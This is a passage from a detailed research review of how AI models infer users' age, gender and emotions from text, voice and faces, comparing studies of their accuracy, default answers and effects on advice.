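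Real conversations would be a better test of a default, but probes are much less accurate on them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on conversations with people who had described themselves. In the later layers, these probes usually did better than random guessing or always naming the largest group, but their best scores were only about 0.7 out of 1 for separating two equally common groups and about 0.4 for distinguishing all the groups in the data. Chen and colleagues' scores of over 90% came from conversations that language models had written to display the attribute.

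In the same paper, Kimi K2.6 chose "18–34" too often and never chose "55+". This default differs from the "child" readings in the template conversations, which suggests that the default age depends on the material and method as well as the model.

### From an estimate to different advice

Steering shows how much a model's estimate of its user can change its answers, but the effect may be far smaller in an ordinary conversation. In a follow-up to the August experiment, steering three small open models toward a richer user raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, the largest significant gap between groups of real users was $571.

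The paper also compared pairs of users to separate the effect of who they were from the effect of what they had discussed. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added between $3 and $14 to the difference in recommended salaries, while discussing different topics added more than $170. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations than usual, and those about job searches led to lower ones. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them.

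The researchers also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and give fair advice to every group. This nearly eliminated the significant differences in answers to political questions, but the average salary gap barely changed, from $337 to $339. The salary gap may have persisted because it came from the topic, or because the models followed the instruction poorly.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a larger effect when they gave GPT-5 a more stereotyped cue, the user's favorite sports. They saved the sports in the chatbot's memory and had it choose between a male-associated and a female-associated occupation. With sports associated with men, GPT-5 recommended the male-associated job 83% of the time. With sports associated with women, the paper gives 62.5%, though its chart could mean that this is the share of *female*-associated jobs. The sports changed the advice under either reading.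 When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", however, GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context, so a test that only stated the user's gender would have missed the effect.

Even a large difference in a model's estimates may not affect its advice. In the follow-up to the August experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered two invented users. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked what salary to request, and Gemini suggested about $147,500 to the first and about $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards to guess their current incomes, it put the first at $800,000 or more and the second at around $85,000. It may have formed these estimates only when asked.

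Requests for entertainment produced clearer differences. The models recommended more romance novels in response to a cheerful message with an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers in response to a blunt one. They also inferred that the cheerful writer was probably a woman. But the models might recommend more lighthearted books in response to a cheerful message regardless of what they infer about the writer.

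Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested style and gender separately in *It's How You Ask*. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used wording that earlier research had found more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The other was more direct. Across four models, requests in the first style tended to get plainer replies, especially for emails and job applications, and GPT-4's replies to them were also less formal. Adding an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name had virtually no effect.

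Part of the style effect may come from the kind of reply a request invites. In the paper's example, "Let's compose an email together" led the chatbot to chat about the task before drafting anything, which would make the whole reply less formal. The sign-off is also a weak test of gender, since people sometimes ask for an email on someone else's behalf.

Probes on Llama-3.2-3B, the model from the August experiment, correctly identified which of two writing styles a user had 98.8% of the time, but the gender of the sign-off name only 71.7% of the time. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender. However, they found that the probes identified style equally well whichever name appeared, and concluded that the model stores the two largely separately. If so, a model could write differently for someone who hedges without first classifying that person as a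 woman. The reply about turbulence might likewise have changed because the emoji made the request sound more emotional, particularly if the probe's "gender" direction also partly reflects style.

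## Estimating age and gender from writing

A few hundred words about someone's own life contain far more evidence than a question about a cruise. In 2024, an informal experiment gave GPT-3.5 essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had posted in 2012, about 300 words per person, and asked for a one-word answer about each writer. The experimenters left out profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender. They compared the model's accuracy with that of always naming the largest class:

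| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50.4% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60.2% |
| Education | 79% | 55.6% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 66% | 53.2% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

The model clearly extracted information about gender. Gender is easier to infer from dating profiles because people write them to describe themselves, but GPT-3.5 still got it right about 80% of the time on essays students wrote on set topics.

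The result for sexuality runs against the idea that models always favor the majority. A model that did so would have called nearly everyone straight and scored about 93%. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 33 writers in every 100, of whom at most 7 were gay or bisexual. It must therefore have labeled at least 26 straight writers gay or bisexual, and it can't have answered "straight" more than 74% of the time. (The experiment's other scores imply that the straight share was nearer 83%, but the model falls well short of that baseline too.)

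GPT-3.5 may have treated the three options in the prompt as closer to equally likely than they are. If 93% of writers are straight, a cue has to be more than 13 times as common among the other writers as among straight ones before "straight" stops being the better guess, and few remarks in a dating profile are that revealing. The model may also have misread cues. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either way the model chose "straight", the largest class, too rarely.

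Age was harder to estimate than gender, partly because the experimenters divided the users at age 30. Many users of a dating site are within a few years of 30, and a person of 29 writes much like one of 32. The model was also too confident. Its probabilities for the two age groups were slightly less accurate than using each group's share of the users as the estimate for everyone.

### How well people do

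People make similar mistakes about gender. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues had players of an online game guess the gender and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. Players who made at least seven guesses got gender right 71% of the time on average, and the majority vote was right for 84% of the users. The majority misjudged 16 of the 98 men and 16 of the 102 women, so it did not default to either gender.

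Some of these errors came from misleading cues. A 16-year-old boy tweeted hearts and affectionate messages, and 77% of 181 players thought he was female. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. For 10.5% of the users, the players' majority vote and a trained classifier both gave the wrong gender. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that any system could do much better from text alone.

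Giving a model more evidence doesn't always make it equally accurate for men and women. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested two OpenAI models that could browse people's accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The newer model, o3, identified men's gender clearly better than women's, while GPT-4o showed no notable gap. As with the anonymized chat logs, the cause could be that the model leaned toward guessing "male" or that the men's accounts revealed more about their gender.

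### Three exam answers that defy stereotype

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when a writer's style suggests the wrong age. The test used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?"

A 17-year-old male student answered formally, calling happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations" and writing that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within and she was happy because she had a roof over her head, food, clothing, a car and a phone. A 45-year-old man said happiness meant having no worries and having season tickets to the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team. He said he was happy even without the tickets, but added "Maybe."

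Six models read all three answers and matched them to the labels "17M", "28F" and "45M", using each label once. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a separate condition, they estimated the ages without seeing any labels. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average confidence | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | 17-year-old's age correct without labels |
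|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| Random matching | 33% | | 67% | |

The least accurate model was also the most confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy within individual models. Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, but Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. In another condition, the models divided 100% among the three labels for each answer. DeepSeek then assigned the correct label only 25% on average, compared with the 88% confidence it had stated for its matches.

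Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When the prompt said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them answers to a written survey made no difference to Fable 5 but raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25% to 46%, which Lee does not explain. GPT-5.6 sometimes declined to answer, mostly with the exam prompt, and some of its refusals included the explanation that an anonymous writing sample is not a reliable guide to age or gender.

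Lee also tried adding a sentence reminding the models that writers may adapt their style to their readers, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. Fable 5 matched every answer correctly, but it was already so accurate that the gain could be chance. The three weakest models showed no detectable change. The reminder may help only models that can find other clues to age once they stop relying on formality.

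After most of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. In some, it said it had taken enthusiasm for sports and a grammatical mistake as signs that the writer was a teenager. Each session started afresh, so the model couldn't use these explanations to improve later answers. The explanations show that a model can describe an error fluently and still make it often.

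All 1,081 sessions in the study used the same three texts. Running so many sessions makes the results more precise for those texts but doesn't show how often models mistake teenagers for adults. If formal writers are usually older, a model that relies on formality could do well on ordinary writing and badly on these texts. The study also has no human comparison, and Lee reports that the signed originals were later lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them. The study does show that several current models can be confidently wrong about a real person's age, and that models differ greatly on the same text.

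### Misread cues or an adult default?

The matching task can separate the two kinds of error, because a model that must use each label once can't call all three writers adults. For a simpler example, suppose there are two texts, one by a teenager and one by an adult, and a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that any writer is an adult. From the writing alone, it rates the teenager's text as twice as likely to come from a teenager as from an adult, and the adult's text as half as likely.

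If the model considers each text separately, it answers "adult" both times. The probability that a teenager wrote the text is only 18% for the first and 5% for the second. If the model knows that exactly one writer is a teenager, it has only two possible matchings to compare:

odds of the correct matching = likelihood ratio of first text ÷ likelihood ratio of second text = 2 ÷ ½ = 4

Both matchings contain one teenager and one adult, so the prior cancels out. The model chooses correctly, at odds of 4 to 1, although it would have called both writers adults if asked about each separately.

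The same reasoning applies to matching three texts with three labels. DeepSeek attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult 90% of the time, well above the 67% expected from random matching. A preference for adults can't explain this error, which comes from cues in the text.

Gender cues, as well as age cues, may have misled the models. Lee attributes the errors to models treating formal, cautious prose as a sign of maturity. However, the three weakest models most often attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old, who was also the only woman. Van Koevering and Field noted that earlier research has found hedges such as "maybe" to be more common among women. A model that treated "I am unsure if I am happy" as a sign of a female writer would have chosen "28F" whatever it inferred about age. Using the same gender in every label would remove this ambiguity.

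Fable 5's results differ and are closer to the two-text example. It gave the 17-year-old's answer the right label in 33 of 36 sessions, but estimated his age correctly only 26% of the time without labels. It apparently recognized the youngest writer but still overestimated his age, as expected from a prior toward adults. The strict scoring may explain some of the drop, since an estimate of 21 counts as an error just as 45 does, and the paper doesn't report the typical estimates. An adult default is therefore plausible in the task without labels, but the study doesn't prove it.

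The exam label's effect is harder to explain. The label lowered accuracy, even though an exam setting might be expected to make formality less informative about age, much as the reminder about readers did. If "community college" had merely led Fable 5 to expect students of a certain age, that expectation would not have affected the matching either, so the label probably changed how the model interpreted the texts.

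### Why seniors can be easier to recognize than teenagers

Mentions of retirement or grandchildren are strong evidence that a writer is older. Teenagers' writing contains fewer clear signs of their age. They may mention school or their parents, but adults also study, teach and have parents, and a 25-year-old could have written much of what teenagers write about friends, music or sports.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of language models by age group. The researchers work at Duolingo, a language-learning company that needs to match sentences to the characters in its app. They tested four models on short invented sentences in eleven languages, using human annotators' labels as the correct answers. The main score is F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

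| Label | F1 of the four models | Recall in an earlier test of one model | Agreement between old and new human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child or teenager | 38.5–43.9% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Adult | 77.5–83.3% | 82% | 0.36 |
| Elderly | 64.0–89.4% | 89% | 0.80 |

The first two columns of figures measure models. The last column measures people, by comparing the original labels with those that annotators assigned later under more detailed guidelines. On its scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

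All four models did far better on older speakers than on children and teenagers. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, since "elderly" was the rarer label, with 113 of the 3,000 sentences compared with 216 for "child". In the earlier test, the model recognized a young speaker only when the evidence was strong. Its "child" labels were correct 95% of the time, but it missed 70% of the sentences that people had labeled "child".

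Part of the problem was that human annotators barely agreed from one round to the next about which sentences came from a child, so a model could hardly agree with them consistently. Gao and colleagues had also deliberately picked many sentences on which a model and the original annotators disagreed. The gap was much smaller on a separate public set in five languages, where GPT-4.1 scored 81% for "child" and 93% for "elderly".

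The definition of "elderly" also made that label easier to predict. It covers anyone identified as a grandparent, so "My grandchildren are playing a lot" counts as elderly even though some people become grandparents in their forties. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a model detects mentions of grandchildren. When the researchers removed the detailed rules from the prompt and kept only brief definitions, F1 for "elderly" fell to between 37% and 83%.

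Descriptions of fictional characters show a similar difference. Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *S-VoCAL*, collected information about characters in 192 novels to help software choose suitable voices for audiobooks. Two people independently assigned 293 characters to an age group, mostly from online summaries and character analyses. The F1 scores for each group measure how well these human annotators agreed, and say nothing about models:

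| Age group | Human agreement (F1) | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Child (0–12) | 0.78 | 16 |
| Teenager (13–17) | 0.44 | 10 |
| Adult (18–59) | 0.90 | 242 |
| Senior (60 and over) | 0.71 | 25 |

The figure of 0.44 is very uncertain because it is based on only ten teenagers, but the annotators' guidelines suggest one reason for the disagreement. They list "grandfather" and "retired" as signs of a senior, but note that "young man" can describe either a teenager or an adult.

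Berthe-Pardo and colleagues give only an overall age score for models. Two small models that read excerpts from the novels scored 0.78 and 0.80, compared with 0.66 for always answering "adult". A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for choosing a neighboring age group, almost erases this advantage, with the models at 0.93 and 0.94 and the constant answer at 0.91. "Adult" is next to both "teenager" and "senior", so always giving that answer earns at least partial credit for nearly every character. An audit that uses lenient scoring for age could therefore miss a default to the middle category.

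Ordinary conversation also changes gradually with age. *Aged to Perfection* (Tang, 2025) trained conventional classifiers, rather than language models, on transcripts of British speakers aged 2 to 91. Words such as "church", "television" and "hospital" were typical of people over 55, while teenagers and young adults swore more. The youngest and oldest groups differed widely, but teenagers overlapped with young adults, and the classifiers mostly confused neighboring groups.

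Tang's results also show a clear default in two classifiers that received only measures such as average word length and vocabulary variety. Their accuracy was 39.6%, and their precision and F1 exactly match those of a program that puts every speaker in one group making up 39.6% of the test set. The best classifier given the actual words reached 73% accuracy. It still did best on young adults, the group that contains the median speaker, even though Tang had balanced the age groups in training. Tang attributes this to the mix of ages in the recordings.

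Seniors are not always easier to recognize, however. In *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (2013), Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues found that both people and automatic systems had difficulty estimating the ages of older Twitter users. Most of the language changes they measured happened at young ages. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) summarizes the finding as language tending to become more uniform after 30. Players in the 2014 guessing game also often underestimated older users' ages.

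These results are consistent if style reveals some ages and subject matter reveals others. Slang and stretched-out words can identify a teenager on social media, but teenagers leave them out of formal exam answers. A 65-year-old's style may be indistinguishable from a 45-year-old's, but a mention of retirement makes the difference obvious. Which age group is harder to recognize therefore depends on what people are writing and who they are writing for.

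Teenagers who state their age are easy to classify, whatever their writing style. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, used GPT-4o mini to find Reddit posts by people aged 13 to 17. The model treated a stated age as strong evidence. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it labeled as teenagers' were labeled correctly, but it missed 26% of the teenagers' posts. A model that assumes writers are adults unless the text indicates otherwise would also mistake teenagers for adults more often than the reverse. The study could not verify the writers' ages, so these figures measure agreement with labels, not with actual ages.

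### When only a transcript remains

Age is very difficult to detect from transcripts of casual speech on any subject. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPARC* using podcasts. A model received about 200 words from one speaker and up to 20 remarks from another, then rated how likely the two were to be in the same age group (under 30, 30 to 60, or over 60), without having to name a group.

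The researchers measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. When the two samples came from different episodes, the results were:

| Do the speakers share the same … | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accent group | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Sex | 0.377 | 0.420 |
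| Age group | 0.459 | 0.481 |

Both models did somewhat better than chance for sex, clearly better for accent, and hardly better for age. None of the eight systems in the study could reliably tell whether two speakers were in the same age group. When the researchers combined pairs from the same and different episodes, Llama's error rate for age rose to 0.546, worse than guessing. The error rate fell when the model received less text, which Tsaprazlis and colleagues interpret as a sign of bias in its answers rather than sensitivity to age.

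Near-chance scores on the age comparisons don't rule out that a transcript could reveal a speaker's age, for example when the speaker mentions a pension or a school exam. The speakers' true ages were unknown, so the researchers used estimates that other models had made from the sound of the recordings. In a check of 50 recordings, those estimates matched the majority of three human listeners 64% of the time for age, compared with 98% for sex. Even a model that judged age perfectly from transcripts would therefore appear to make many errors. Comparing two speakers is also harder because a model can go wrong by misjudging either one.

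## Estimating age and gender from voices and faces

A recording of speech includes the sound of the voice, which a transcript lacks. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested how well four models use this cue: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, which anyone can download, Gemma 3n (Google), Qwen 2.5 Omni (Alibaba) and Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft).

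The recordings came from Common Voice, which has clips of 1 to 15 seconds, and Casual Conversations, which has longer recordings of people reading from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* or answering questions. Elobaid used 120 recordings for each age group and each gender, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within five years of the speaker's age. The temperature was 0, so each model gave its most probable answer.

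### The same age for almost half the speakers

On the short clips, Gemini answered "35" for almost half the speakers, whatever their age. The last column of this table shows how a program that always answered "35" would score:

| Speaker's age | Gemini answered "35" | Gemini's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "35" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47% | 25% | 0% |
| 30–39 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 40–49 | 47% | 32% | about 10% |
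| 50 and over | 45% | 0% | 0% |

If answers within five years count as correct, a program that always answers "35" is right for anyone aged 30 to 40, which covers everyone in their thirties and, if ages are evenly spread, a tenth of people in their forties. Its accuracy is therefore 100 points higher for people in their thirties than for those over 50, even though it doesn't use the recordings. Gemini's gap between the same two groups is 90 points, so its 90% accuracy for people in their thirties is not evidence that it can recognize them.

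Gemini's accuracy averaged 37% over the four groups, compared with 27.5% for the constant answer. Its other answers raised the average, but they may have depended little on the voice either. Gemini placed 28% of all speakers in their forties, including 32% of those who actually were. Assigning the same mix of ages at random would have been correct for about 28% of that group.

The other models had different defaults. Gemma's most common answer was 25, while Phi and Qwen usually chose 30.

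Gemini's default also changed with the material. On the longer recordings, 56% of its answers were below 30. Its accuracy was 95% for the youngest group and between 10% and 26% for the others. Its answers rose with the speaker's age, but most were too low. The most common answer was 20 for speakers under 40, 35 for speakers in their forties and 45 for speakers over 50. The passage from *The Idiot* may have contributed to the low answers, since it describes two men of about 26 or 27.

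The ranking of these models may depend on the test. Qwen had the highest age accuracy of Elobaid's four models on Common Voice. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) also used English clips from Common Voice, but it averaged F1 over the age groups, which penalizes a model for always giving the same answer. On that test, Qwen 2.5 Omni at the same size scored 17 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 scored 43.

### Why older faces look younger to a model

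In photographs from the first edition of Casual Conversations, the open-weight models estimated age correctly for only 8.3% to 31.7% of people aged 70 or over. Gemini did so for about 40%.

Phi's and Qwen's estimates rose with age but leveled off too early. Their most common answer for people under 30 was "30", and for people over 70 they answered "60" about two-thirds of the time. An answer of "60" is always more than five years off for someone over 70, so a model can score close to zero on this group even if it distinguishes them from younger people.

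Software built to estimate age from faces has a milder form of the same problem. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that its model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people, switching from one to the other between about 30 and 40. Moving an uncertain estimate toward a typical age reduces the average error, so some of this bias is expected even in a good system.

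An average error also may not show the direction of the mistakes. In *VLAgeBench* (2026), GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.93 years on average for faces of people aged 0 to 116. That figure would be the same whether the model guessed too low or too high for older people.

In Elobaid's evaluation, skin tone was the clearest case of a model giving nearly the same answer every time. The models rated skin tone from 1 to 6, and a rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the labelled type. Qwen rated 99.8% of one set of faces as type 3, so it scored 100% for types 2, 3 and 4, and 0% for types 1, 5 and 6.

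### Gender and missing answers

The models mostly identified gender correctly from faces. In the first edition of Casual Conversations, every model correctly classified at least 93% of women and 97% of men. Phi was an exception on the second edition, where it correctly classified 55% of women and 42.5% of men. The prompt for the second edition also asked for the person's country, but the images were different too, so the cause of Phi's low scores is unclear.

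Voices produced much larger gaps:

| Model | Women, short clips | Men, short clips | Women, longer recordings | Men, longer recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 91% | 84% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemma 3n | 75% | 18% | 75% | 85% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 58% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

On the short clips, Phi identified none of the men correctly. It labeled 67% of them female and gave no usable answer for almost all the others.

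Elobaid counts missing answers as errors, and Phi gave a usable label for only 60% of women. Among the people it labeled, it classified 97% of women and nearly all men as female. Its 58% accuracy for women therefore mostly measures how often it answered rather than whether it could recognize a woman's voice.

Counting missing answers as errors also makes Phi's age gap look smaller. Under that rule, Phi scored 53% for people in their thirties and 2% for people over 50, a gap of 52 points. Among speakers who received an answer, it scored 88% and 3%, a gap of 85 points. Leaving out missing answers can also mislead, because a model that answers only the easy cases will look more accurate than it is. Reporting coverage alongside accuracy avoids both problems.

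Gemma and Phi both defaulted to female on the shorter recordings. On the longer ones, Gemma's accuracy for men rose from 18% to 85%, as one would expect if stronger evidence had outweighed a prior, while Phi still called almost everyone female. The longer recordings had different speakers, however, so length may not be the only reason Gemma improved.

### Was the information in the recordings?

Specialized classifiers can identify a speaker's gender from short clips that some general models often misclassify. *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) describes one, built by researchers in Singapore, that was right on 93.9% of English clips from Common Voice. MERaLiON-2, a general audio language model, was right on 52.1%. When the researchers gave MERaLiON-2 the classifier's prediction along with the audio, its accuracy on another English collection rose from 50% to 97%. The general model could therefore use a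 speaker's gender when given it, even though it could not reliably identify it from the audio alone.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Spoken DialogSum*, made a similar comparison for both attributes. They generated conversations with synthetic voices and had each system choose among four age groups and two genders:

| System | Age accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized classifier (Wav2Vec2) | 66.3% | 95.4% |
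| Qwen-Audio | 48.8% | 51.0% |
| WavLLM | 31.4% | 59.7% |

Qwen-Audio's weighted F1 for gender was 34.5%, which matches the score a program would get by always returning the same gender if 51% of speakers had that gender. The program's F1 would be 0.675 for that gender and 0 for the other, so the average weighted by group size would be 0.51 × 0.675, or about 34.5%.

The comparison favors the specialized classifier, because Lu and colleagues obtained their "true" labels from a classifier of the same kind. But the specialized classifier scored almost the same on EMODB, a separate collection of real speech, with 67.7% for age and 95.7% for gender. The sound clearly contained enough information to identify gender. Age is harder even for a specialized system, so a general model's errors on age may partly reflect weak evidence in the sound.

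### A wider test of speech models

In October 2026, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight open-weight speech models. They wanted to know whether the models could recognize a speaker's gender and age, whether they used this information when it was irrelevant, and whether they could use it when asked. The voices were synthetic. These are the results for recognition on one of their datasets, in which all the speakers in the age test were men:

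| Model | Women | Men | Elderly | Young adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 99.9% | 99.6% | 85.8% | 29.5% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 10.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 | 97.4% | 94.1% | 29.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.2% | 85.5% | 27.6% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.3% | 79.9% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 78.0% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
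| Voxtral | 93.4% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 85.7% |

Most models recognized gender well, but Mistral's Voxtral correctly identified only 11.1% of men. It scored 11.9% for men on a second dataset, so the result wasn't peculiar to one set of voices. Small model size can't explain every default toward "female", because Voxtral, with 24 billion parameters, is one of the largest models in the test.

Audio Flamingo 3 labeled every elderly man as young. When the options were "child" and "adult", it labeled 96% of adults as children. The model may favor younger ages, but the order of the options could also explain these errors. The published prompts list "young" before "elderly", "child" before "adult" and "male" before "female", and the model favored the first option in all three cases.

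### When gender is irrelevant

To test whether models used gender where it didn't matter, Ambilduke and colleagues had them choose the more appropriate continuation of a spoken sentence. One option fitted a stereotype about the speaker's gender and the other contradicted it. The models also received written transcripts, which contained no information about the speaker's voice.

Averaging the published results for the eight models gives the share of choices that fitted stereotypes about women:

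| What the model received | Woman speaking | Man speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 55% | 55% |
| Recording | 57% | 55% |
| Recording, with the speaker's gender stated in the prompt | 62% | 52% |

The models slightly preferred these continuations even without a voice. Hearing a woman instead of a man made a difference of only 2 points, while stating the speaker's gender increased the difference to about 9. The voice alone had the largest effect on MOSS-Audio, at 7 points. It had practically no effect on Voxtral, as expected, since Voxtral gave most men and women the same label, which shows that equal treatment can result from a failure to recognize gender.

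The models also made little use of the voice when the prompt told them to adapt to the speaker. In this test, they had to choose between, for example, a men's and a women's watch. On average, they chose the women's version for 76% of women and 61% of men. MOSS-Audio had correctly identified 97% of the men in these recordings, but chose the men's version for only 44% of them. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, the models chose the matching version for an average of 99% of women and 94% of men.

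In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of voice. They played models matched recordings of men and women saying the same words, then asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the gender of 99% of both men and women. Its odds of choosing the job associated with women were about 1.9 times as high for a woman's voice as for a man's. Voxtral identified gender correctly only 53.5% of the time and showed no significant stereotyping.

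Holtermann and colleagues also lowered the pitch of the highest voices to match the lowest. The adjectives that models chose for the two groups then no longer differed significantly, so pitch was at least part of the cause. The sentence-continuation test may have given a different result because continuing a sentence depends less on the voice than describing the speaker does. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

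### What newer models do

Elobaid's three open-weight models have only 3 billion to 5.6 billion parameters, and Qwen has since released newer speech models. Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a successor, Gemini 3 Flash, but *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) found it little better at identifying gender. On short spoken questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91.0% for a much smaller specialized model. The paper doesn't give separate results for women and men, so a default to one gender might not show in these figures.

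OpenAI's older audio models complicate the comparison because they don't always answer. GPT-4o Audio declined to infer gender in Holtermann and colleagues' test, but *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025) reports that the model inferred gender with 86% accuracy.

In June 2026, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested newer systems that hold live spoken conversations. They had four synthetic older voices read lines written for a young child, then asked each system for the speaker's age. Each system answered 40 times:

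| System | Answers giving an adult age |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 2 of 40 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 0 of 40 |

GPT Realtime 2 typically estimated the speakers' age at around five. Five people who heard the same voices gave median ages between 40 and 85. These errors are cue-driven, because the systems judged age from the childish words instead of the sound of the voice. The test used only four voices and deliberately misleading scripts, and it doesn't show which age these systems would return for a short, neutral sentence.

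## Classifying emotion

Researchers can check someone's age against a date of birth, but they have no such record of emotion, so they compare a model's answer with a label that a person chose from a list. The lists vary by dataset. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, has 27 emotions plus "neutral". MELD, which contains lines from the sitcom *Friends*, has six plus "neutral". EmoryNLP also uses lines from *Friends*, but its labels include "peaceful" and "powerful".

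"Neutral" is often the largest class in emotion datasets. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at 30% in EmoryNLP, 48% in MELD and 83% in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that of the 36,308 GoEmotions comments with a single label, 12,823 are labeled neutral and 39 are labeled grief.

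More than one label can also be reasonable for the same line. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 lines from each of four datasets, then counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five agreed on only 35% of the lines, and most of those were neutral. Some of a model's apparent errors are therefore defensible readings.

Most of these emotion labels come from observers rather than writers. If a sad person writes a cheerful message, an observer would label it "joy" but the writer would label it "sadness", so a model that chooses one label can't match both.

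A model can be biased about emotion in two ways. It can return one label too often for everyone, which is a default in the sense used so far. It can also assign different emotions to a man and a woman in the same situation, which requires some information or assumption about gender.

### In text, most models underuse "neutral"

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared four models with human annotators on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. Neutral was the most common human label. The table shows how much more or less often each model used a label than people did, in percentage points:

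| Model | Neutral | Disapproval | Annoyance | All 28 labels added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −12.2 | +18.2 | +9.7 | +57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.8 | +15.6 | +10.5 | +76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +27.0 | +1.0 | +100 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.0 | +4.0 | +12 |

Three of the four models overused disapproval and underused neutral, so their most overused label was not the most common one. Only Qwen overused the largest class. (The paper's main text gives Claude a larger shortfall in neutral, 12 to 14 points, than its full table does.)

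The last column, derived from the paper's full results, shows that part of the excess arises because the researchers scaled the human labels to add up to 100% for each comment, while a model could select several labels at full weight. Llama selected about two per comment. The prompt encouraged this because it called for all labels that applied and reserved "neutral" for comments with no specific emotion.

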